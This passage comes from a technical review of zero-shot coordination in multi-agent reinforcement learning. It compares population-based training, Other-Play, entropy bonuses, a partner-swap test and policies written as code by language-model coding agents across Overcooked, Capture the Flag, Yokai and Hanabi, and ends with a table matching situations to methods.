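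Teiletche and colleagues wrote all the test partners as scripts in advance, without a language model, and never showed them to the language model that generates partners. The test still probably favours PopGen, because a script that sticks to one job is more like PopGen's own training partners than like a neural network or a person. The researchers did not test with people, and they say that a human study is still necessary.

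The baselines were also small. The Fictitious Co-Play sets came from four runs and the final Overcooked policies trained for 4 million frames, whereas Strouse and colleagues used 32 runs and a billion steps. The experiment is good evidence that, with limited training, four well-chosen partners beat four that arose by chance. We don't yet know how PopGen would compare with Fictitious Co-Play at full scale.

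### Signs that the policy is not adapting

Counting what the policy does with each partner shows whether it has settled into one safe role. In the Overcooked tests, the Fictitious Co-Play cook put no onions in the pot with any of the four partners. It served soup for a partner that loaded and started the pot. With a partner that only plated and served, it did almost nothing, and the pair scored 0. The self-play cook picked up 22 dishes per game with a partner that filled the pot but never started it, and served no soup. PopGen's cook served 8.1 soups for the partner that loaded and started the pot, and loaded 5.2 onions for one that only served. CoMeDi's cook mostly loaded onions, which suited the partners that served and explains its higher scores with them.

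A policy that ignores its partner can still score very well with partners who share its habits. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, Yu and colleagues paired the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had trained only with onion cooks, with a script that puts tomatoes in the pot, and the pair scored 15.6. An agent trained with partners that had random extra rewards scored 277.9 with the same script. With people who preferred onions, the two agents scored almost the same, 344 and 340, so testing only with those players would have missed the fault that the tomato script exposed.

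The policy may also do well only with weak partners, because it has learned to do the whole job alone. In Counter Circuit, one cook can carry ingredients round the kitchen, but two cooks are faster if they pass them across the counter. When people played this layout with the agents of Yu and colleagues, those trained with randomly rewarded partners passed onions across the counter more often than the Fictitious Co-Play agents did. The policy's score with each partner can be compared with the score that partner gets alongside the policy it trained with, which Ni and colleagues use as their upper bound. This is more useful than checking whether the score rises from weak to strong partners, since a strong partner delivers more soups anyway. If the policy comes close to the bound with beginners but falls far short of it with experts, it is working alone.

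## When a diverse set of policies is worth its cost

Strouse and colleagues used at least 96 processor-days to train 32 partner policies before they began training the final agent. That computation is worthwhile in some games. In others, a single self-play run does just as well, or a method that needs less computation removes the mismatch.

### Population size in four games

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues ran the same experiment in four games. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking raises a player's immediate reward but reduces the group's later reward. In Traffic Navigation, eight players cross a grid with walls and try to reach their goals without colliding. The other two games were Overcooked and a four-player version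 of Capture the Flag.

The researchers trained populations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents in each game, and also 16 in Capture the Flag, always on one map. They drew the players for each episode at random from the population, and all of the agents kept learning. To check that larger populations were more varied, they estimated how likely two random members were to act differently in the same situation. This measure, expected action variation, runs from 0 to 1 and rose with population size in all four games.

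Agents from one population then played with agents from another. In HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation, population size did not affect rewards. In Overcooked, agents from larger populations earned higher rewards (p = 0.0077, with 20 training runs per size). In Capture the Flag, the researchers rated each population with the Elo system from chess, which converts a difference in ratings into an expected share of wins.

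| Agents in the population | Elo rating | Expected share of wins against the next smaller population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 751 | |
| 2 | 936 | 74% |
| 4 | 1042 | 65% |
| 8 | 1123 | 61% |
| 16 | 1145 | 53% |

Adding a second agent to the population brought the largest gain. Going from 8 agents to 16 doubled the number of networks to train, but the larger population would win only 53% of its games against the smaller one. Hui and colleagues argue that limited computing power has kept most populations small and hidden the gains from larger ones. However, their own five-player Hanabi agents did worse with fifteen partners than with five.

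Agents in HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation also became more varied as their populations grew, but they didn't benefit from it. Perhaps the agents didn't need to respond differently to different partners. Picking apples greedily is rewarded whatever the neighbours do, and a driver who watches for other cars may not need to know their habits.

McKee and colleagues also varied the map instead of the partners, training single agents on between one and 10,000 maps and testing them on 100 new ones. In Capture the Flag, the rating on new maps was 258 after training on one map, 1248 after 100 and 1369 after 10,000. (These ratings come from a separate set of matches, so they can't be compared with those in the table.) Extra maps require no extra networks, but on the map that all the agents had trained on, the rating peaked at 1245 with 100 maps and fell to 1124 with 10,000.

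### The most varied population did worst

The evidence against diversity for its own sake comes from a paper by Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They compared five populations in six Overcooked kitchens. Four of the populations, each with 36 policies, came from methods described earlier: Fictitious Co-Play, the entropy bonus of Zhao and colleagues, the trajectory measure of Lupu and colleagues, and the random event rewards of Yu and colleagues.

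The researchers built the fifth with quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions that differ in ways the practitioner specifies. They counted how many onions and dishes a team picked up and how many ingredients it put in the pot, divided the possible counts into 1,000 cells, and kept the best-scoring team for each cell. The search started from one trained network and changed only the weights of its last layer.

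They then trained one agent with memory on each population, using three seeds, and tested it with unfamiliar partners from a public benchmark. The table shows how much the partners varied in skill, measured by the variance of their scores, and in the jobs they did, measured by the logarithm of the volume that their event counts span.

| Population | Variation in skill | Variation in jobs | Loss after a partner swap | Score with unfamiliar partners |
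|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random event rewards | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Entropy bonus | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| Trajectory measure | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Quality-diversity search | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The population with the most varied jobs produced the worst agent. To find out why, Hedayatian and colleagues changed the agent's partner halfway through a game and measured the loss:

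$$\Delta_{ij} = J_{ii} - J_{ij}$$

J_ii is the score when training partner i plays the whole game, and J_ij is the score when partner j replaces it at half-time. An agent that has learned its partner's habits should lose points after a swap. The agent from the quality-diversity population did slightly better after a swap, which suggests that it had learned one way of playing and ignored its partner.

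Across the five populations, the rank correlation with the final score was 0.7 for the swap test, 0.3 for variation in skill and −0.4 for variation in jobs. With only five populations, a correlation of 0.7 or more would turn up about 12% of the time even if the rankings were unrelated. Without the quality-diversity population, the correlation for jobs changes from −0.4 to 0.2, so the negative result depends on that one population.

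That population was also unusual in that its members had similar levels of skill. The agents of Strouse and colleagues did much worse without weak partners, and the lack of weak partners could explain much of the failure here too. The test partners also came from a method like that of Yu and colleagues, which may have helped the top-ranked agent.

Both findings can hold because they concern different population sizes. McKee and colleagues went from one training partner to a few, and any competent second partner exposes an agent to something new. Hedayatian and colleagues compared populations that were all large, where the kind of difference mattered more than the amount. If an agent can't tell its partners apart early enough to adapt, its best response to all of them is a compromise, and more variety only makes that compromise safer. *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot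 Coordination* (2024) explores a related idea by varying how predictable the training partners are.

The swap test needs only the finished agent and its training partners, so it is worth running before anyone pays for a larger population.

### Forming a convention during the game

Gessler and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play on the six layouts of Overcooked V2, where agents trained with plain self-play score well with their training partners but badly with unfamiliar ones. For cross-play, they paired two Fictitious Co-Play agents trained from different seeds.

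| Layout | With a copy of itself | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 64 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 86 | 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 35 | 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 95 | 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 22 | 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 45 | 13 |

On four of the layouts, these cross-play scores beat those of plain self-play, which were negative. But wrong dishes lose points, so a cook who did nothing all game would also have beaten self-play there.

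The Test-Time layouts require a skill that this kind of training leaves out. Only one cook sees the recipe, and the other can't learn it from anything in the kitchen. The cooks can send each other signals, but strangers have no agreed meaning for them. They have to settle on one during the first few deliveries, and their only feedback is whether each delivery succeeded.

A Fictitious Co-Play agent trains with frozen self-play partners, each of which already has a fixed code. At best, the agent learns to work out its partner's code. It gets no practice at agreeing on a code with a partner that is also looking for one, as it must when paired with another agent of its own kind. This would explain why the agents score so little even with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues suggest a similar reason, that a partner like itself is unlike those the agent saw in training.

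That can't be the whole explanation. On Demo Cook Simple, where self-play with augmented starting states reached 112 in cross-play, Fictitious Co-Play reached 1, so its agents were probably just weak. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population and say a larger one might help. Chirra and colleagues later tested two more population methods on the same layouts, Zhao and colleagues' entropy bonus and GAMMA, which generates partners with a learned model. The entropy method reached 83 on Grounded Coordination Ring, but all the other scores for the two methods were 17 or lower.

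### Removing conventions instead of covering them

A population prepares an agent for many conventions. The alternative is to train so that every run ends at the same one.

Hu and colleagues explain their method, Other-Play, with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play always settles on one of the nine, and two separate runs pick the same one only a ninth of the time, so their average score is 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the sensible choice because it is the only one a stranger can single out.

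No set of self-play pairs would contain that solution, however large it was. Other-Play finds it by changing the training objective to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{\phi\in\Phi} J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Φ is the set of symmetries, the relabellings of the game that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. |Φ| is the number of symmetries, and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabelling by φ, so the objective is the average score over all symmetries. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every episode. The program shuffles the nine equal levers separately for each agent but leaves the 0.9 lever in place, so agents that have learned to pull lever 3 match only a ninth of the time.

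Other-Play only works if the partner uses it too. In a ten-round lever game where players see each other's choices, two Other-Play agents score 9 points. An Other-Play agent scores 0 with a self-play agent that always pulls the same 1-point lever, whereas an agent that copies its partner's last choice averages 9.1 with that partner. Other-Play therefore suits partners whose developers will also use it, while training an agent to handle many conventions suits partners who won't change.

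Other-Play also requires someone to list the game's symmetries. In Hanabi, it is easy to see that the colours are interchangeable. Gessler and colleagues found no symmetries that hold throughout Overcooked V2, so they worked layout by layout and shuffled the recipe ingredients. Their Other-Play agents scored between −11 and 62 in cross-play.

In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) try to learn the symmetries instead, and they use a broader definition. Suppose two conventions both earn 1 point in total, one at the first step and the other at the second. Swapping them changes when the reward arrives, so Other-Play doesn't count the swap as a symmetry, and separate training runs can still settle on different conventions. Muglich and colleagues look for any relabelling that turns one top-scoring joint policy into another. Agents trained with these relabellings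 coordinated better with partners they hadn't trained with than agents trained with the game's exact symmetries did.

A large entropy bonus can make separate training runs choose compatible actions without training several policies per agent. Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions. They get 2 points if both choose the first or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The third action pays 1 whatever the partner does. With a bonus weight of 1.0 or less, some runs chose the first action and others the second. At 1.2, every run chose the third.

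The recipe is to train a few seeds at each of several bonus weights, have each trained policy take its most likely action, and use a weight at which the self-play and cross-play scores agree. Earlier work on Overcooked never used a weight above 0.1, but Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play could keep improving up to 0.5. In four-player Hanabi, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10 out of 25.

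Finding the right weight takes many training runs. In two-player Hanabi, the search used four seeds at each of ten weights. At more than 40 hours per seed, the main network alone took at least 67 processor-days, not far below the compute used for the 32 runs by Strouse and colleagues.

In Yokai the bonus helped, but the agents could not learn with a bonus large enough to close the gap between self-play and cross-play. With nine cards and perfect memory, a large bonus raised the cross-play score from 1.6 to 4.1 while self-play stayed at 7.5, according to benchmark results reprinted by Chirra and colleagues. Other-Play reached 4.8 in cross-play.

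Compatibility between seeds is also weak evidence of compatibility with other partners. Chirra and colleagues paired Hanabi policies with bots trained on human games. Policies trained with a large bonus scored 24.43 with other seeds but averaged 11.64 with the bots, while ordinary policies scored 15.63 with other seeds and averaged 13.60 with the bots. The bonus had led every run to the same convention, which differed from the one people use.

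### Policies written by coding agents

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported a method in which a coding agent writes each policy as a program, without training a network. The agent, a language model with tools for editing and running code, gets a written description of the game and two hours to work. It is told to score well with partners written independently in other runs, but it can test its policy only in self-play. Each run starts in an empty workspace with a differently worded prompt. The finished program plays without calling the language model.

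Four leading models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1) each beat every trained method in cross-play on all six Overcooked V2 layouts. Each model was run with six seeds.

| Layout | Best trained method, cross-play | Four coding agents, cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 (Fictitious Co-Play) | 129 to 137 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 83 (entropy bonus across the population) | 130 to 150 |
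| Test-Time Simple | 7 (GAMMA) | 155 to 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 23 (Fictitious Co-Play) | 120 to 218 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 (self-play with augmented states) | 174 to 197 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 (Other-Play) | 162 to 211 |

The gap is widest on the Test-Time layouts, so these programs can form a convention with a stranger. Chirra and colleagues found code that signals the cook's intended convention, detects when the partner departs from it, and then sets up another. In Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play.

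The models might have already read about these kitchens, although GPT-6 Astra couldn't correctly name any of the six layouts, and the agents also did well on two layouts that the researchers designed themselves. Runs of language models are also less independent than random seeds. They draw on much of the same text, so they may share a sense of what the obvious signal would be. Chirra and colleagues accept this and point out that people rely on shared understanding in the same way.

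The method also depends on the instructions and the model. When asked for the highest self-play score instead, the stronger models wrote more specialised policies, with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, scored 8 and 4 in cross-play on the two Test-Time layouts.

Hanabi is the exception. The table gives average scores out of 25. The last column gives the scores of a program written by Hanabi enthusiasts, which follows the H-group conventions, a published set of rules for interpreting hints.

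| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play | Bots trained on human games | H-group program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, small entropy bonus | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Policy gradient, large entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1, with the H-group rules | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
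| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The coding agents fell well short of the strongest trained policies in self-play and cross-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write a program that tracks what a long history of hints implies about hidden cards, whereas a network with memory learns this over billions of steps. But the agents could read the H-group rules and follow them, and ordinary training offers no direct way to do that.

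The last row combines the two. The researchers trained a network by self-play with a large entropy bonus and an extra term that rewards choosing the action the code would have chosen. The network kept nearly all the skill of the trained policies and did best with both kinds of human-like partner.

### What trained populations are still for

A coding agent needs a written description of the rules, the observations and the possible actions. This is easy to provide for cooking on a grid or card games, but not for a robot that has to judge from a camera image whether its partner is about to let go of a table. A network can learn to make that judgement from experience.

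Continuous control is a related case. In Simmons and colleagues' moon lander, partners differ in reaction time and in how they press keys, which a list of conventions would miss. Language models already write control programs for robots, so code may catch up here too, but the three games that Chirra and colleagues tested all have just a few discrete actions.

Chirra and colleagues studied only cooperation, but competitive games give a stronger reason to keep several policies. As in the ten-round example, an opponent can study a fixed program and prepare a reply, so the agent has to mix strategies. In a large game, the hard part is finding which strategies to mix and how often to play each. Methods that train against a growing pool of opponents, like the one by Lanctot and colleagues, search for that mixture.

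Populations and code can also be combined. In some runs, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test its policy against, which amounts to a small population that takes minutes instead of days to produce. PopGen trains a network on partners written as code. When the partners will be people with their own habits, there is better evidence for training on a population than for writing the policy as code, because Strouse and colleagues tested with real players and Chirra and colleagues did not.

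### Choosing a method

| Situation | What the tests show | Method |
|---|---|---|
| One developer controls all the agents | Seeds reach different scores | Train several and keep the best. If they all find the same poor solution, alter the rewards. |
| Any partners | Cross-play is close to self-play, and both are high | Keep one policy |
| Unfamiliar partners or maps | The gap mostly closes when training starts from augmented states | Augment the states or vary the maps before adding partners |
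| Partners whose developers will use the same recipe | A larger entropy bonus closes the gap and scores stay high | Use the large bonus, or Other-Play if the symmetries are known |
| Partners with fixed, unknown habits, in a game long enough to observe them | Partners with different conventions need different responses | Train a population that includes early checkpoints, then one adaptive policy, and run the swap test |
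| One simultaneous move with a stranger | No information about the partner before acting | Look for an option that stands out to everyone. A population can't help the agent adapt. |
| Partners must agree on signals during play, and the rules fit in a written description | Trained methods score near zero in cross-play | Have a strong coding agent write the policy, and pair it with policies from other models |
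| Partners follow a published convention | Cross-play between seeds is high, but scores with people who use the convention are low | Have a coding agent turn the convention into code and use the code to guide training |
| Opponents who can study the agent | A policy trained only to beat the agent wins easily | Train against a pool that includes past versions, and mix strategies during play |
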